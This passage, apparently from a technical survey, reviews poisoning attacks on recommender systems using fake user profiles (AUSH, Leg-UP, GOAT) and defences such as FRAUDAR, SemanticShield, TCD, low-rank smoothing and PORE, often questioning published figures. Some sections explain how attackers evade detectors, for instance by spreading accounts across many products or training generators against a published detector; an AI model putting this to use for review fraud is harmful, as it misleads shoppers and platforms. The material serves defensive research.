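Other detectors look for groups of fake accounts. An early one, PCA-VarSelect, calculates how each pair of users' ratings vary together. In Li and colleagues' tests, it worked fairly well on old attacks, catching 75% of bandwagon accounts on MovieLens 1M, but it caught none of the fakes from four attacks that used machine learning. It also flagged about 17% of real users.

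Newer group detectors gave inconsistent results in the same tests. One of them, DGA-MFCA, looks for accounts with synchronised ratings. On MovieLens, it caught every fake user from three of the attacks, including the random attack, and between 10% and 28% of those from the other three, including the bandwagon attack. More sophisticated attacks were therefore not always harder to detect.

In *Graph-Based Fraud Detection in the Face of Camouflage*, Hooi, Shin and colleagues designed FRAUDAR to detect accounts that hide among honest activity. It searches for a set of accounts and items with unusually many links between them for the set's size, giving less weight to links to popular items. Fillers don't help the attacker much, because links to items outside the set don't change its density.

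FRAUDAR is suited to catching a business that sells fake reviews and uses the same accounts for many customers, but it is a poor fit for an attack on one film. AUSH's 50 fake users, their target and the three selected films form a group of 54 members with 200 links, or 3.7 per member. MovieLens 100K as a whole has 100,000 links among 2,625 users and films, or 38 per member. FRAUDAR gives less weight to links to popular films, but this doesn't close the gap, so the fakes are not a dense group by this measure.

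All of the fake users must still favour the target, and no generator can remove that pattern without giving up the attack. CoDetector, the method in *Collaborative Shilling Detection Bridging Factorization and User Embedding*, relies on this pattern and describes each user by their ratings and by who else rated the same items. *Estimating user behavior toward detecting anomalous ratings in rating systems* (2016) first compares users to produce a list of suspects. It then uses the pattern by looking for items the suspects have in common, which clears many of the real users.

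That second step can remove nearly all the false alarms. In the shop with a million accounts, suppose all 5,000 fakes promote one product, which one real customer in 1,000 also rates highly. If real users are flagged regardless of whether they favour the product, the list of 14,450 suspects includes 4,500 fakes and only about 10 real users who favour it. The product is easy to find because 31% of the suspects favour it, compared with 0.6% of all accounts. Keeping only the suspects who favour it raises the precision from 31% to 99.8%.

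The advantage disappears if the attacker spreads the same accounts over 500 equally popular products, with ten fakes for each. About nine flagged fakes and ten flagged real users then favour each product. Together they make up 0.13% of the suspects, while 0.10% of all accounts favour the product, and such a small difference would not stand out among thousands of products. Ten fakes may be too few to promote most products, but they can be enough for an obscure one.

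### The order of clicks

Some shops record the order in which people view or buy things. A table of ratings doesn't include this order, so an attacker who trains a generator on such a table has to invent the order.

In *On Detecting Data Pollution Attacks On Recommender Systems Using Sequential GANs*, Shahrasbi, Mani and colleagues (2020), from Walmart's research laboratory, used a GAN as a defence. They trained it on shopping sessions that were probably genuine, such as those of very active, logged-in customers. Each session is a sequence of items, and a language model represents each item using its title, description and brand. The generator learns to produce believable sessions, while the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The trained discriminator then checks the remaining sessions.

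Shahrasbi and colleagues tested their GAN detector on 3.4 million grocery orders from Instacart and 1.85 million browsing sessions from an unnamed shop. The simulated attackers imitated sessions that contained frequently recommended items, then replaced one item with the target. A simpler detector, which flagged sessions that a sequence model found improbable, caught almost none of these. The GAN did much better, especially on the denser grocery data and against larger attacks, although its scores appear only in a chart.

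The result is encouraging, but the test conditions favoured the defence. For Instacart, the researchers randomly split the customers into a clean half and a half to be polluted, so the training data contained none of their simulated attacks. A shop could not guarantee that its own training data were free of attacks. The researchers also wrote the attacks by hand, so the test doesn't show whether a GAN can detect sessions that another GAN produced.

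GAN theory doesn't determine what score the discriminator will give an unfamiliar attack, because the formula for the best discriminator, $p_{\text{data}}/(p_{\text{data}}+p_g)$, becomes 0/0 for a session that neither the real data nor the generator would produce. Shahrasbi and colleagues argue that the discriminator learns a tight boundary around real sessions. That may happen in practice, but the GAN's objective doesn't guarantee it.

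### The timing of ratings

Timing is a more basic clue. Suppose a product normally receives two top ratings a day. Fifty fake ones in one day would be obvious. Spread over 100 days, they would raise the total from about 200 to 250. If ratings arrive independently, that total normally varies by about 14, so the excess would still be noticeable. Spread over a year, the same 50 would raise the total from about 730 to 780, which is within ordinary variation.

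If an obscure product gets seven top ratings a year, fifty more would stand out however slowly they arrived. Attackers often want to promote this kind of product. An operator would still have to rule out innocent causes of the increase, such as an advertisement or an award.

TH-GNN combines a graph of users, reviews and items with the time between each user's reviews and numerical summaries of the text. Swarup and colleagues report that it caught 87.5% to 89.2% of AUSH's fake users on four datasets, with a false-alarm rate of 3.8%. Against Agent4SR, which uses language models to imitate customers, it caught 82.5% to 84.3%, with a false-alarm rate of 4.4%. Removing the timing information reduced performance more than removing the text did.

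These results need great caution because the reported figures are inconsistent. Swarup and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.87 when fakes equal 1% of real users, but the detection and false-alarm rates they report would give a precision of 18% and an F1 score of about 0.30 at that proportion. At those rates, an F1 score of 0.87 would require roughly one fake for every four real users.

The test's design raises further doubts. AUSH produces ratings without dates, and Swarup and colleagues don't explain how they assigned them, so they may have created the timing clue themselves. They also let each fake user rate 10% of the catalogue. In the Amazon book data that is 15,200 books, while the average real user has reviewed about nine. If the fake users rated that many, counting ratings would have been enough to catch them.

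### Classifiers trained on known attacks

A classifier can learn which clues to use from labelled examples, as the cloud API detector in the previous section does. SemanticShield is the strongest recent example. Li and colleagues ran six attacks on three datasets, then trained a small language model on the resulting fake users and an equal number of real ones. Training penalised the model more for missing a fake user than for flagging a real one.

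The table gives the averages over the six attacks. The last column applies these rates to the shop with 5,000 fakes among a million accounts.

| Dataset | Fakes caught | Real users wrongly flagged | Precision in the example shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | 100% | 0.07% | 88% |
| MIND news | 99.4% | 0.24% | 68% |
| Amazon clothing | 99.7% | 0.51% | 50% |

Half of the flagged accounts would be fake even in the last row, a far higher share than with most other detectors. Training on fakes clearly helped. A much larger language model without this training caught 92.7% of the fakes on MovieLens but wrongly flagged 0.72% of real users, about ten times as many as the trained detector.

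SemanticShield may have detected GOAT's fake users by how many items they had. Li and colleagues gave every fake user the same number, the average for real users, and a classifier could learn to recognise that. SemanticShield also uses item titles and descriptions, which a ratings generator doesn't receive. These may not have exposed GOAT's fake users, because most of each one's items are copied from a real person's list and should look coherent.

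SemanticShield still needs its most demanding tests. Li and colleagues did not try it on Leg-UP or on agents that choose products to fit a written character. Swarup and colleagues use the name SemanticShield for a baseline that works differently, by comparing the text of reviews with that of an average user. Its F1 scores of 71% to 72% against Agent4SR are therefore little evidence of how well the original would perform.

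### RecAD's comparison

Most of these figures come from people testing their own attack or detector. In *RecAD*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2023) built a software library that runs attacks and detectors under common settings, and compared six detectors. The attacks included Leg-UP, WGAN and Tang and colleagues' two-level attack. In the table, the first number is the share of fake users caught and the second is the share of real users wrongly flagged.

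| Detector | Tang and colleagues' attack | Leg-UP | WGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| BayesDetector | 91.0% / 5.4% | 91.3% / 5.5% | 89.9% / 5.7% |
| CoDetector | 84.6% / 13.9% | 84.3% / 11.5% | 84.4% / 12.7% |
| DegreeSAD | 63.0% / 15.5% | 63.2% / 15.9% | 63.2% / 16.0% |
| Catch the Black Sheep | 18.4% / 0.8% | 32.5% / 0% | 34.3% / 0% |
| PCASelectUser | 3.4% / 1.5% | 5.7% / 1.4% | 5.7% / 1.4% |
| SemiSAD | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

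The first three detectors, which learned from labelled real and fake users, appear much better than the others, but their published precision is possible only if the test had about 1.6 real users for every fake one. BayesDetector's precision against Leg-UP was 91% in that test, but the same detection and false-alarm rates would give a precision of 8% in a shop where 0.5% of accounts are fake.

Each of these three detectors also did almost equally well against every attack. DegreeSAD caught 62.7% of the fakes from the crude random attack and 63.2% of Leg-UP's. Attacks this different should not produce such similar results. One possible explanation is that most of the fakes in these tests came from a shared set of labelled examples, so the figures are weak evidence about GANs in particular.

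The detector Catch the Black Sheep flagged about a third of the fake users from both GANs and hardly any real ones. Its detection rate was close to the 36% that the Leg-UP paper reported on MovieLens 100K, and it raised far fewer false alarms. Its results for the random attack are unusable because the published precision of 0.92 and detection rate of 0.65 cannot produce the published F1 score of 0.97.

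SemiSAD flagged nobody, yet its F1 score for recognising real users was between 0.94 and 0.96, simply because most users were real.

Wang and colleagues also retrained the recommender after PCASelectUser had removed the profiles it flagged from MovieLens 1M. Leg-UP went from the highest hit ratio in the top ten to the lowest, while the average attack and WGAN became more successful. Wang and colleagues suggest that these fakes were too realistic or too unfamiliar for the detector to catch, which would explain why the attacks still worked after the filtering but not why they worked better.

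Chance is another possibility, because the attacks had little effect on this dataset to begin with. Target films reached the top ten for 0.50% of users before any attack and 0.94% under Leg-UP. On Amazon games, the hit ratio rose from zero to 18.5% under Leg-UP and 16.5% under WGAN, so that dataset would have been a better test of filtering. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting both the accounts a detector catches and the hit ratio after filtering. This is sensible because a detector could catch most of the fake accounts and still leave enough to promote the target.

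### What "undetectable" has meant

Attack papers have used very different tests to support claims of stealth. This table lists the main tests, with false-alarm rates calculated from the published figures where necessary.

| Attack | Test | Dataset | Fakes caught | Real users wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christakopoulou and Banerjee's | Distance from real ratings | MovieLens | No detector | No detector |
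| AUSH | Catch the Black Sheep | MovieLens 100K | 18% | About 5% |
| Leg-UP | Catch the Black Sheep | MovieLens 100K | 36% | About 4% |
| DLDA | Average anomaly scores | MovieLens 100K | Not given | Not given |
| IndirectAD | Catch the Black Sheep and a pair-counting detector | Amazon books | Not given | Not given |
| AlignPoison | Catch the Black Sheep | Amazon products and short videos | 0% to 1.2% | 1% |

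AlignPoison's test is the clearest because its designers fixed the false-alarm rate in advance. The other tests don't allow a fair comparison, since an attack can appear stealthier than a rival merely because its designers set a stricter threshold, used a smaller dataset or chose a detector that looks for something else. Mao and colleagues describe IndirectAD's results as a trade-off between effect and detectability, and say the results don't prove that no detector could catch the attack.

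The average scores for DLDA are particularly hard to interpret. Qiao and colleagues conclude that its fakes evade "a broad spectrum of anomaly detectors", but an average doesn't show how many accounts would cross a detector's threshold. They also compare the average number of links per user, which is 12.3 for real users, 15.2 for DLDA's fakes and 15.6 for AUSH's. The difference between real users and DLDA's fakes could be chance, since there are only about nine fakes, but it is hardly evidence of a close match.

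The largest gap in these tests is the lack of a detector retrained on the new fakes. Catch the Black Sheep uses known fakes only as starting points, so it can't learn the traits specific to a new generator, as a classifier could. A fair test would train a classifier on half of the new fakes and test it on the other half, with the halves drawn from separate runs of the attack so that near-copies don't appear in both. If the classifier did no better than chance, that would be good evidence that the fakes resemble real users, at least in the features it used.

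To show convincingly that an attack is stealthy, a study would also need to report the detection rate at a low, fixed false-alarm rate, such as 0.1%, on a dataset large enough to measure it. The study would need to test detectors that use group behavior and timing as well as single profiles, and report the attack's hit ratio for the same fake profiles. An AUC far below 0.5 should be treated as a warning rather than evidence of stealth.

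### Training against the detector

Publishing a detector also lets attackers train against it. A GAN's discriminator is already a detector, and an attacker could add the published detector to the generator's loss, just as Leg-UP adds a surrogate recommender. If the published detector provides no gradient, the attacker could train a neural network to imitate it, or change the fake profiles by trial and error.

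This is a serious objection to any fixed detector, and the recent tests don't resolve it. The fakes that SemanticShield and TH-GNN caught came from attacks designed without knowledge of those detectors. Swarup and colleagues leave attacks aimed at their timing signal for future work. Nguyen and colleagues, whose AGAS attack already adapts to filtering, argue that defences must handle whole campaigns, not only isolated profiles.

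An attacker who has a detector's published code still lacks the private data the operator trains it on, the threshold the operator chose and any signals the operator has added, such as login records. The site also doesn't have to reveal which accounts it has ignored. If a campaign fails, the attacker can't easily tell whether the site filtered the accounts or the attack was too weak, and each new attempt uses up more accounts.

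Evasion also limits what fake profiles can do, as IndirectAD's trade-off shows. Slowing a campaign delays its effect, and spreading accounts over more targets leaves fewer for each. An attacker can optimise against all known detectors at once, but only with profiles that still promote the target.

The operator can also retrain the detector on fakes that staff or customers have reported. This works best against attackers who reuse a generator. If the generator is new, the first campaign may change the recommendations before the operator has any labelled examples to train on.

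## Limiting the damage of fake users that go undetected

Some defences limit the damage fake users can do without removing them from the data. The operator can train the recommender to depend less on any small group of profiles, prove a limit on how much of a recommendation list an attack can change, or make each account more expensive to run.

### Adding helpful fake users

Adversarial training, the method behind APR, disturbs a recommender while it learns. It minimises

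$$L(\Theta)+\lambda L(\Theta+\Delta^*),\qquad \Delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\epsilon}L(\Theta+\Delta)$$

where $L$ is the training error, $\Theta$ the user and item vectors, and $\Delta^*$ the most harmful change to those vectors of size $\epsilon$ or less. The recommender learns to work well even when its own parameters are slightly wrong. But attackers don't change the parameters directly. They add users. Wu, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Fight Fire with Fire*, argued that this mismatch makes ordinary adversarial training a weak defence against poisoning, which fits GOAT's success against APR.

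An alternative defense, adversarial poisoning training (APT), adds its own invented users to the training data, with ratings chosen to lower the model's error on that data rather than to mislead it. APT approximates each invented user's influence on the error instead of retraining the model to measure it. The operator can't tell which existing profiles are fake, so the invented users also make the model fit the attacker's ratings a little better. APT therefore relies on honest ratings greatly outnumbering false ones.

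Wu and colleagues tested APT against five attacks on four datasets. They report that it protected the recommender much better than earlier methods and improved accuracy in most cases. They also proved that APT can raise an upper bound on robustness. An upper bound is the most robust a model could be, so raising it doesn't guarantee any particular level of protection.

In 2026, *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* tested its attack on MovieLens 1M against APT, PamaCF (which adjusts the disturbance in adversarial training to each user) and a filter that removes suspected fakes. All three defences reduced the attack's effect, but it still promoted its targets more than older attacks did under the same defences.

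### Protecting the users most at risk

An attack usually changes the recommendations of only a few users, so disturbing every user's vector equally may be unnecessary. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Shortest Plank*, found that the attacker's item was most likely to reach the users whose tastes the model had fitted best. A model that fits every pattern in a person's history also learns the false links that fake users create.

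Their method, VAT, is meant to apply larger disturbances to these users. The printed formula appears to do the opposite. It multiplies the maximum disturbance by

$$g(L_u)=\sigma\!\left(\left(\frac{L_u-\bar L}{\bar L}\right)^{-1}\right)$$

where $L_u$ is the user's training error, $\bar L$ the average error, and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For a user with a below-average error, $g$ is always under 0.27, while for one with an above-average error it is over 0.5. This may be a misprint, but anyone rebuilding VAT from the paper would need to check.

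VAT did better than APR in most of the published tests. On Yelp data, Tang and colleagues' attack put a target in the top 50 for 1.76% of LightGCN's users without a defence, 1.14% with APR and 0.93% with VAT. Both defences also made ordinary recommendations more accurate. For matrix factorisation on clean Gowalla data, the hit ratio for places people really visited rose from 11.4% to 13.1% with APR and 13.4% with VAT, perhaps because the disturbances stop the model from fitting its training data too closely. None of the four attacks used a GAN, and all were weak even without a defence.

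### Three models that teach each other

*Securing Recommender System via Cooperative Training* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a defence called TCD and tests it against several attacks, including AUSH. TCD trains three recommenders at once. Whenever two of them predict the same whole-star rating for a film that a user has not rated, the third adds that prediction to its training data. The added ratings make each fake rating a smaller share of that data.

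The table shows HR@50 for randomly chosen targets. There were 3% as many fake users as real ones, and the attacker could see 40% of the data.

| Dataset | Attack | Before attack | No defence | Adversarial training | TCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 100K | Average | 5.4% | 20.5% | 20.9% | 5.4% |
| MovieLens 100K | AUSH | 5.4% | 33.4% | 33.9% | 5.3% |
| MovieLens 100K | GCoAttack | 5.4% | 50.1% | 47.8% | 10.3% |
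| MovieLens 1M | Average | 0 | 27.3% | 10.2% | 0.6% |
| MovieLens 1M | AUSH | 0 | 31.7% | 6.0% | 0.5% |
| MovieLens 1M | GCoAttack | 0 | 30.0% | 18.4% | 36.6% |

The undefended figures for MovieLens 1M come from the study's main attack results because its defence table seems to repeat some figures for an attacker who saw only 20% of the data.

TCD removed almost all of AUSH's effect on both datasets and also improved accuracy. On MovieLens 1M under AUSH, the hit ratio for films that users really liked was 12.6% with TCD, compared with 10.4% for an undefended model on clean data and 4.6% with adversarial training. TCD's drawback is the computing time needed to train three models and predict millions of missing ratings.

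The same team trained its own attack, GCoAttack, against TCD. On MovieLens 1M, the attack was more effective with the defence than without it. TCD's three models all learn from the same poisoned data, so they can predict the same false rating and pass it on to each other in training. This is good evidence that a defence that works against existing attacks may stop working once attackers know about it.

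Fake profiles that resemble real ones can also weaken TCD. On the small FilmTrust dataset, TCD protected less well against AUSH when it used fewer of the predicted ratings. Wang and colleagues suspect that AUSH's realistic profiles lead the models to predict the same false ratings, which have more effect when there are fewer predictions in total.

### Smoothing out the ratings

In *Low-rank Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks in Recommender Systems*, Entezari and Papalexakis of the University of California, Riverside, tried to remove the attack from the data before training. They cut the table of ratings into small patches, used singular value decomposition to find the main patterns in each, and rebuilt each patch without the weaker patterns. A small group of fake users should contribute mostly to those weaker patterns.

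They tested this on MovieLens 100K against Christakopoulou and Banerjee's GAN attack, Tang and colleagues' attack, and both together. The table gives hit ratios in the top ten.

| Fake users from | Target, no defence | Target, defended | Other films, no defence | Other films, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 14.3% | 17.0% | 82.9% | 80.1% |
| GAN attack | 15.1% | 12.4% | 82.7% | 81.7% |
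| Tang and colleagues | 18.2% | 16.5% | 83.5% | 82.5% |
| Both | 23.5% | 15.7% | 84.5% | 82.9% |

The defence worked best against the combined attack, but it lowered overall accuracy by 1.6 percentage points. That attack was very large, with 250 fake users among 943 real ones. Little can be concluded from the result for the GAN attack, because the attack raised the target's hit ratio by only 0.7 points. The defence itself raised that ratio by 2.7 points on clean data, so rebuilding the ratings changes recommendations even when there is no attack.

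In a test on Gowalla with 1% fake users, Tang and colleagues' attack raised the targets' hit ratio from 10.2% to 14.2%. A mild version of the defence lowered it to 11.4% with no loss of overall accuracy. A stronger version lowered it to 10.0%, but the overall hit ratio fell from 75.8% to 71.7%.

Smoothing should work less well when the fakes form a strong pattern of their own, for example when many of them promote the same obscure item. Profiles copied from real users are also a problem, because their filler ratings fit the main patterns that the defence keeps.

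### A GAN on the defender's side

In *A Dual Defense Design Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025), Dang, Nanda and colleagues at the University of Technology Sydney combined robust training with a detector to protect the neural recommender NeuMF. The robust training adds random noise and a penalty on large weights to the loss, which makes it harder for a few ratings to change the model much.

They tested the defence against one attack, which builds fake profiles using a model of the poisoned recommender and does not involve a GAN. On MovieLens 100K with 5% fake users, the defence cut the hit ratio in the top ten from 1.51% to 0.49% for random targets and from 2.06% to 0.21% for unpopular ones. It was less effective on Last.fm music data, where the ratio for random targets fell from 2.43% to 1.83%, while a rival defence lowered it to 1.63%. A standard measure of ranking quality changed by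 less than 0.002 on all three datasets.

These effects are small, and the attack was weak. A film ranked at random on MovieLens 100K would appear in the top ten for 0.59% of users, but with 0.5% fake users and no defense, the attack got its film there for only 0.34%. That share of fake users is still ten times the smallest that IndirectAD used, so the tests don't show whether robust training stops attacks with very few fake users.

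Dang and colleagues use two GANs to detect fake users. The first generates extra profiles that resemble trusted real users, because trusted data are scarce. The second trains on the enlarged set, and its discriminator scores every account and flags those below a threshold. They report accuracy and recall (the detection rate) of about 90%, and an F1 score of about 85%. These figures are consistent only if nearly a third of the test accounts were fake, so precision would be much lower in an ordinary shop, where fake accounts are rarer. The detector also needs a set of users that the operator already knows to be real.

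### PORE: a guarantee from counting

Tests of robust training cover particular attacks, and GCoAttack shows how a new one can change the result. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *PORE*, instead proved a limit that holds for every possible set of fake ratings, as long as the number of fake users stays below a chosen bound. PORE works with any recommendation algorithm:

1. It draws a random subset of users, for example 200 of the 943 in MovieLens 100K, and trains a recommender on their ratings alone.
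2. It repeats this many times. The main experiments used 100,000 recommenders.
3. Each recommender votes for one film for every user in its subset.
4. Each user receives the ten films with the most votes.

A subset that happens to contain no fake users produces the same votes as it would have without the attack. The attacker can influence only the other subsets, and their number follows from simple counting. With $n$ real users, $e$ fake ones and $s$ users in each subset,

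$$\frac{B}{A}=\frac{\binom{n+e-1}{s-1}}{\binom{n-1}{s-1}}-1$$

Here $A$ is the number of possible subsets that contain a given real user and no fakes, and $B$ is the number that contain that user and at least one fake. In MovieLens 100K, one fake user adds 267 contaminated votes for every 1,000 clean ones, and five fake users add 2,262.

The proof assumes the worst case, in which every contaminated recommender votes exactly as the attacker wants, but even then the attacker has a limited number of votes. To push a user's favourite film out of the top ten, ten other films must overtake it. Suppose the favourite has 300 of the 1,000 clean votes and its ten strongest rivals have 40 each. With five fake users, those rivals share 400 clean votes and 2,262 contaminated ones, an average of 266 each, so at least one of them must stay behind the favourite. With six, the average would be 353, and the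 favourite could drop out.

The same argument covers any chosen set of films. If each recommender casts one vote, at least $r$ films from the set remain in a list of length $N$ whenever

$$a_r>\frac{1}{m}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{m}b_j+B\right),\qquad m=N-r+1$$

where $a_r$ is the number of clean votes for the set's $r$-th strongest film, and $b_1,\dots,b_m$ are the clean votes for the $m$ strongest films outside the set. If the set is the user's original list, the result says how many of those recommendations must survive. If it is a set of films the user is known to like, the result gives a minimum accuracy under attack.

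There are far too many possible subsets to train a recommender on each, so PORE estimates the votes from a sample of subsets and allows for the sampling error. With the settings in the main experiments, the chance that the guarantee is wrong for even one user is at most 0.1%.

These formulas do not depend on the ratings the fake users give. A crude bot that rates the whole catalogue contaminates as many subsets as a perfect imitation of a real customer, so a better generator does not help the attacker weaken the guarantee. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows every real user's ratings and every detail of the algorithm.

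### What PORE can't promise

PORE's guarantee covers few fake users. Even if every clean recommender voted for the same film, the main settings for MovieLens 100K could protect that film against at most 10 fakes, about 1% of the real users. On MovieLens 1M, with 500 users in each subset, the limit is 27, or 0.45%. In practice the votes are more divided, so the guarantee covers even fewer. To guarantee anything against AUSH's 50 fake users, PORE would have to train each recommender on about 46 users or fewer. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that smaller subsets make PORE more robust but less accurate.

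PORE also protects against attempts to spoil recommendations in general, whereas most attackers in this field try to promote a chosen item, a problem Jia and colleagues leave to future work. Even if PORE guarantees that nine of a user's ten recommended films will stay on the list, the attacker's film could take the tenth place. Only a guarantee for all ten would keep it out, and PORE can never provide one with the main settings for MovieLens 100K, because ten films that share 1,000 clean votes can't all have more than 100 each, while a single fake user adds 267 votes that could all go to the attacker's film.

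PORE loses little accuracy when there is no attack. On MovieLens 100K, users had rated 33.3% of the films in PORE's top ten recommendations, compared with 33.1% for a single recommender that compares items. On MovieLens 1M, the figures were 26.3% and 27.0%. With BPR as the underlying algorithm, PORE was more accurate than a single model on both datasets by this measure. These tests used larger subsets than the main experiments, but Jia and colleagues report that subset size made little difference when there was no attack.

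The larger drawback is the computation needed to train so many recommenders. Far fewer than 100,000 are enough for accurate recommendations, but using more gives a stronger guarantee. For MovieLens 10M, which has about ten million ratings, Jia and colleagues used only 1,000 recommenders because each took longer to train. Calculating the guarantee also requires ratings that contain no fakes, which an operator under attack may not have.

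### Making accounts expensive

PORE needs a limit on the number of fake users. Jia and colleagues justify one by the effort of registering and maintaining accounts, but they do not estimate that effort. The attack experiments don't estimate it either, since the attacker gets a fixed number of accounts and each rating is assumed to take no effort. The argument for purchase checks, verification and limits on new accounts is therefore based mainly on arithmetic rather than measurements of that effort.

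**Purchase checks.** A shop can ignore ratings from people who have not bought the product. Buying the target costs a seller little, because most of the money comes back. The fillers, which fake users rate to resemble real ones, are more expensive because the seller has to buy them from others. AUSH's 50 profiles contain 4,650 filler ratings on MovieLens and 250 on the Amazon car products. A purchase check would not stop every attack, though. RAGAN's attack on DeepCoNN used about seven accounts, which at seven ratings each would need only about 50 purchases. The check also doesn't help services that learn from clicks.

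Requiring a phone number or an identity document to verify each account makes fake accounts more expensive for an attacker. If a verified account costs $10, an attack with 10,000 accounts costs $100,000, but one with IndirectAD's 500 accounts costs $5,000. Verification doesn't help against an attacker who takes over real customers' accounts, which have already passed it.

**Less weight for new accounts.** The operator can multiply each user's part of the training error by a weight that grows with the account's age. In the neighbourhood example at the start, two fake users raised a predicted rating from 2.33 to 3.4. If each fake user counted a tenth as much as an established user, the prediction would rise only to 2.5. An attacker can respond by opening accounts early and waiting. The weighting would also give real newcomers less influence on what the system learns.

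The closest experimental evidence comes from weighting accounts by how suspicious they look instead of by age. GraphRfi combines a recommender with a fraud detector and reduces the influence of suspected accounts during training. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with LightGCN on Yelp data, GraphRfi cut the bandwagon attack's hit ratio from 1.29% to 0.96%, but the random attack's rose from 0.38% to 0.43%. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Recommendation from Adaptive Fraudster Detection*, Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2022) designed an attack that still worked against GraphRfi. They traced the weakness to its need for correct user labels, which are hard to get in practice. Weighting accounts by age would avoid this problem because it doesn't need those labels.

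### Manipulation of real services

The clearest documented case of abuse dates from 2002, twelve years before the first GAN. Wang and colleagues cite an incident in which Amazon investigated a complaint and found that its site was recommending an unrelated book alongside a Christian classic. Users had caused this by deception. It may be one of the two cases that Lam and Riedl mentioned.

People also buy and sell fake reviews. Fan (2021), in tutorial slides on attacks against recommenders, points to a UK government announcement that Facebook and eBay had pledged to combat this trade. Together with the fake stars on GitHub, this shows that people pay for false signals of popularity. This evidence doesn't show how much those signals changed a recommender's suggestions, or whether a generative model produced any of them.

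An attack's success on public datasets is weak evidence that it would work on a live service. Li, Lou and colleagues argued in 2021 that existing attacks worked on offline data but were impractical on real social websites, and set out to build a practical one. Researchers have little chance to check this, because production data containing known fake users are not readily available, as Cheng and colleagues note.

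None of these cases has a documented link to a GAN or any other generative model, but such a link would be hard to establish because a five-star rating leaves the same record whether a person, a fixed rule or a neural network chose it. Copied histories or repeated phrases might suggest that a program was used, but an investigator would probably need the attacker's code or messages to identify what kind.
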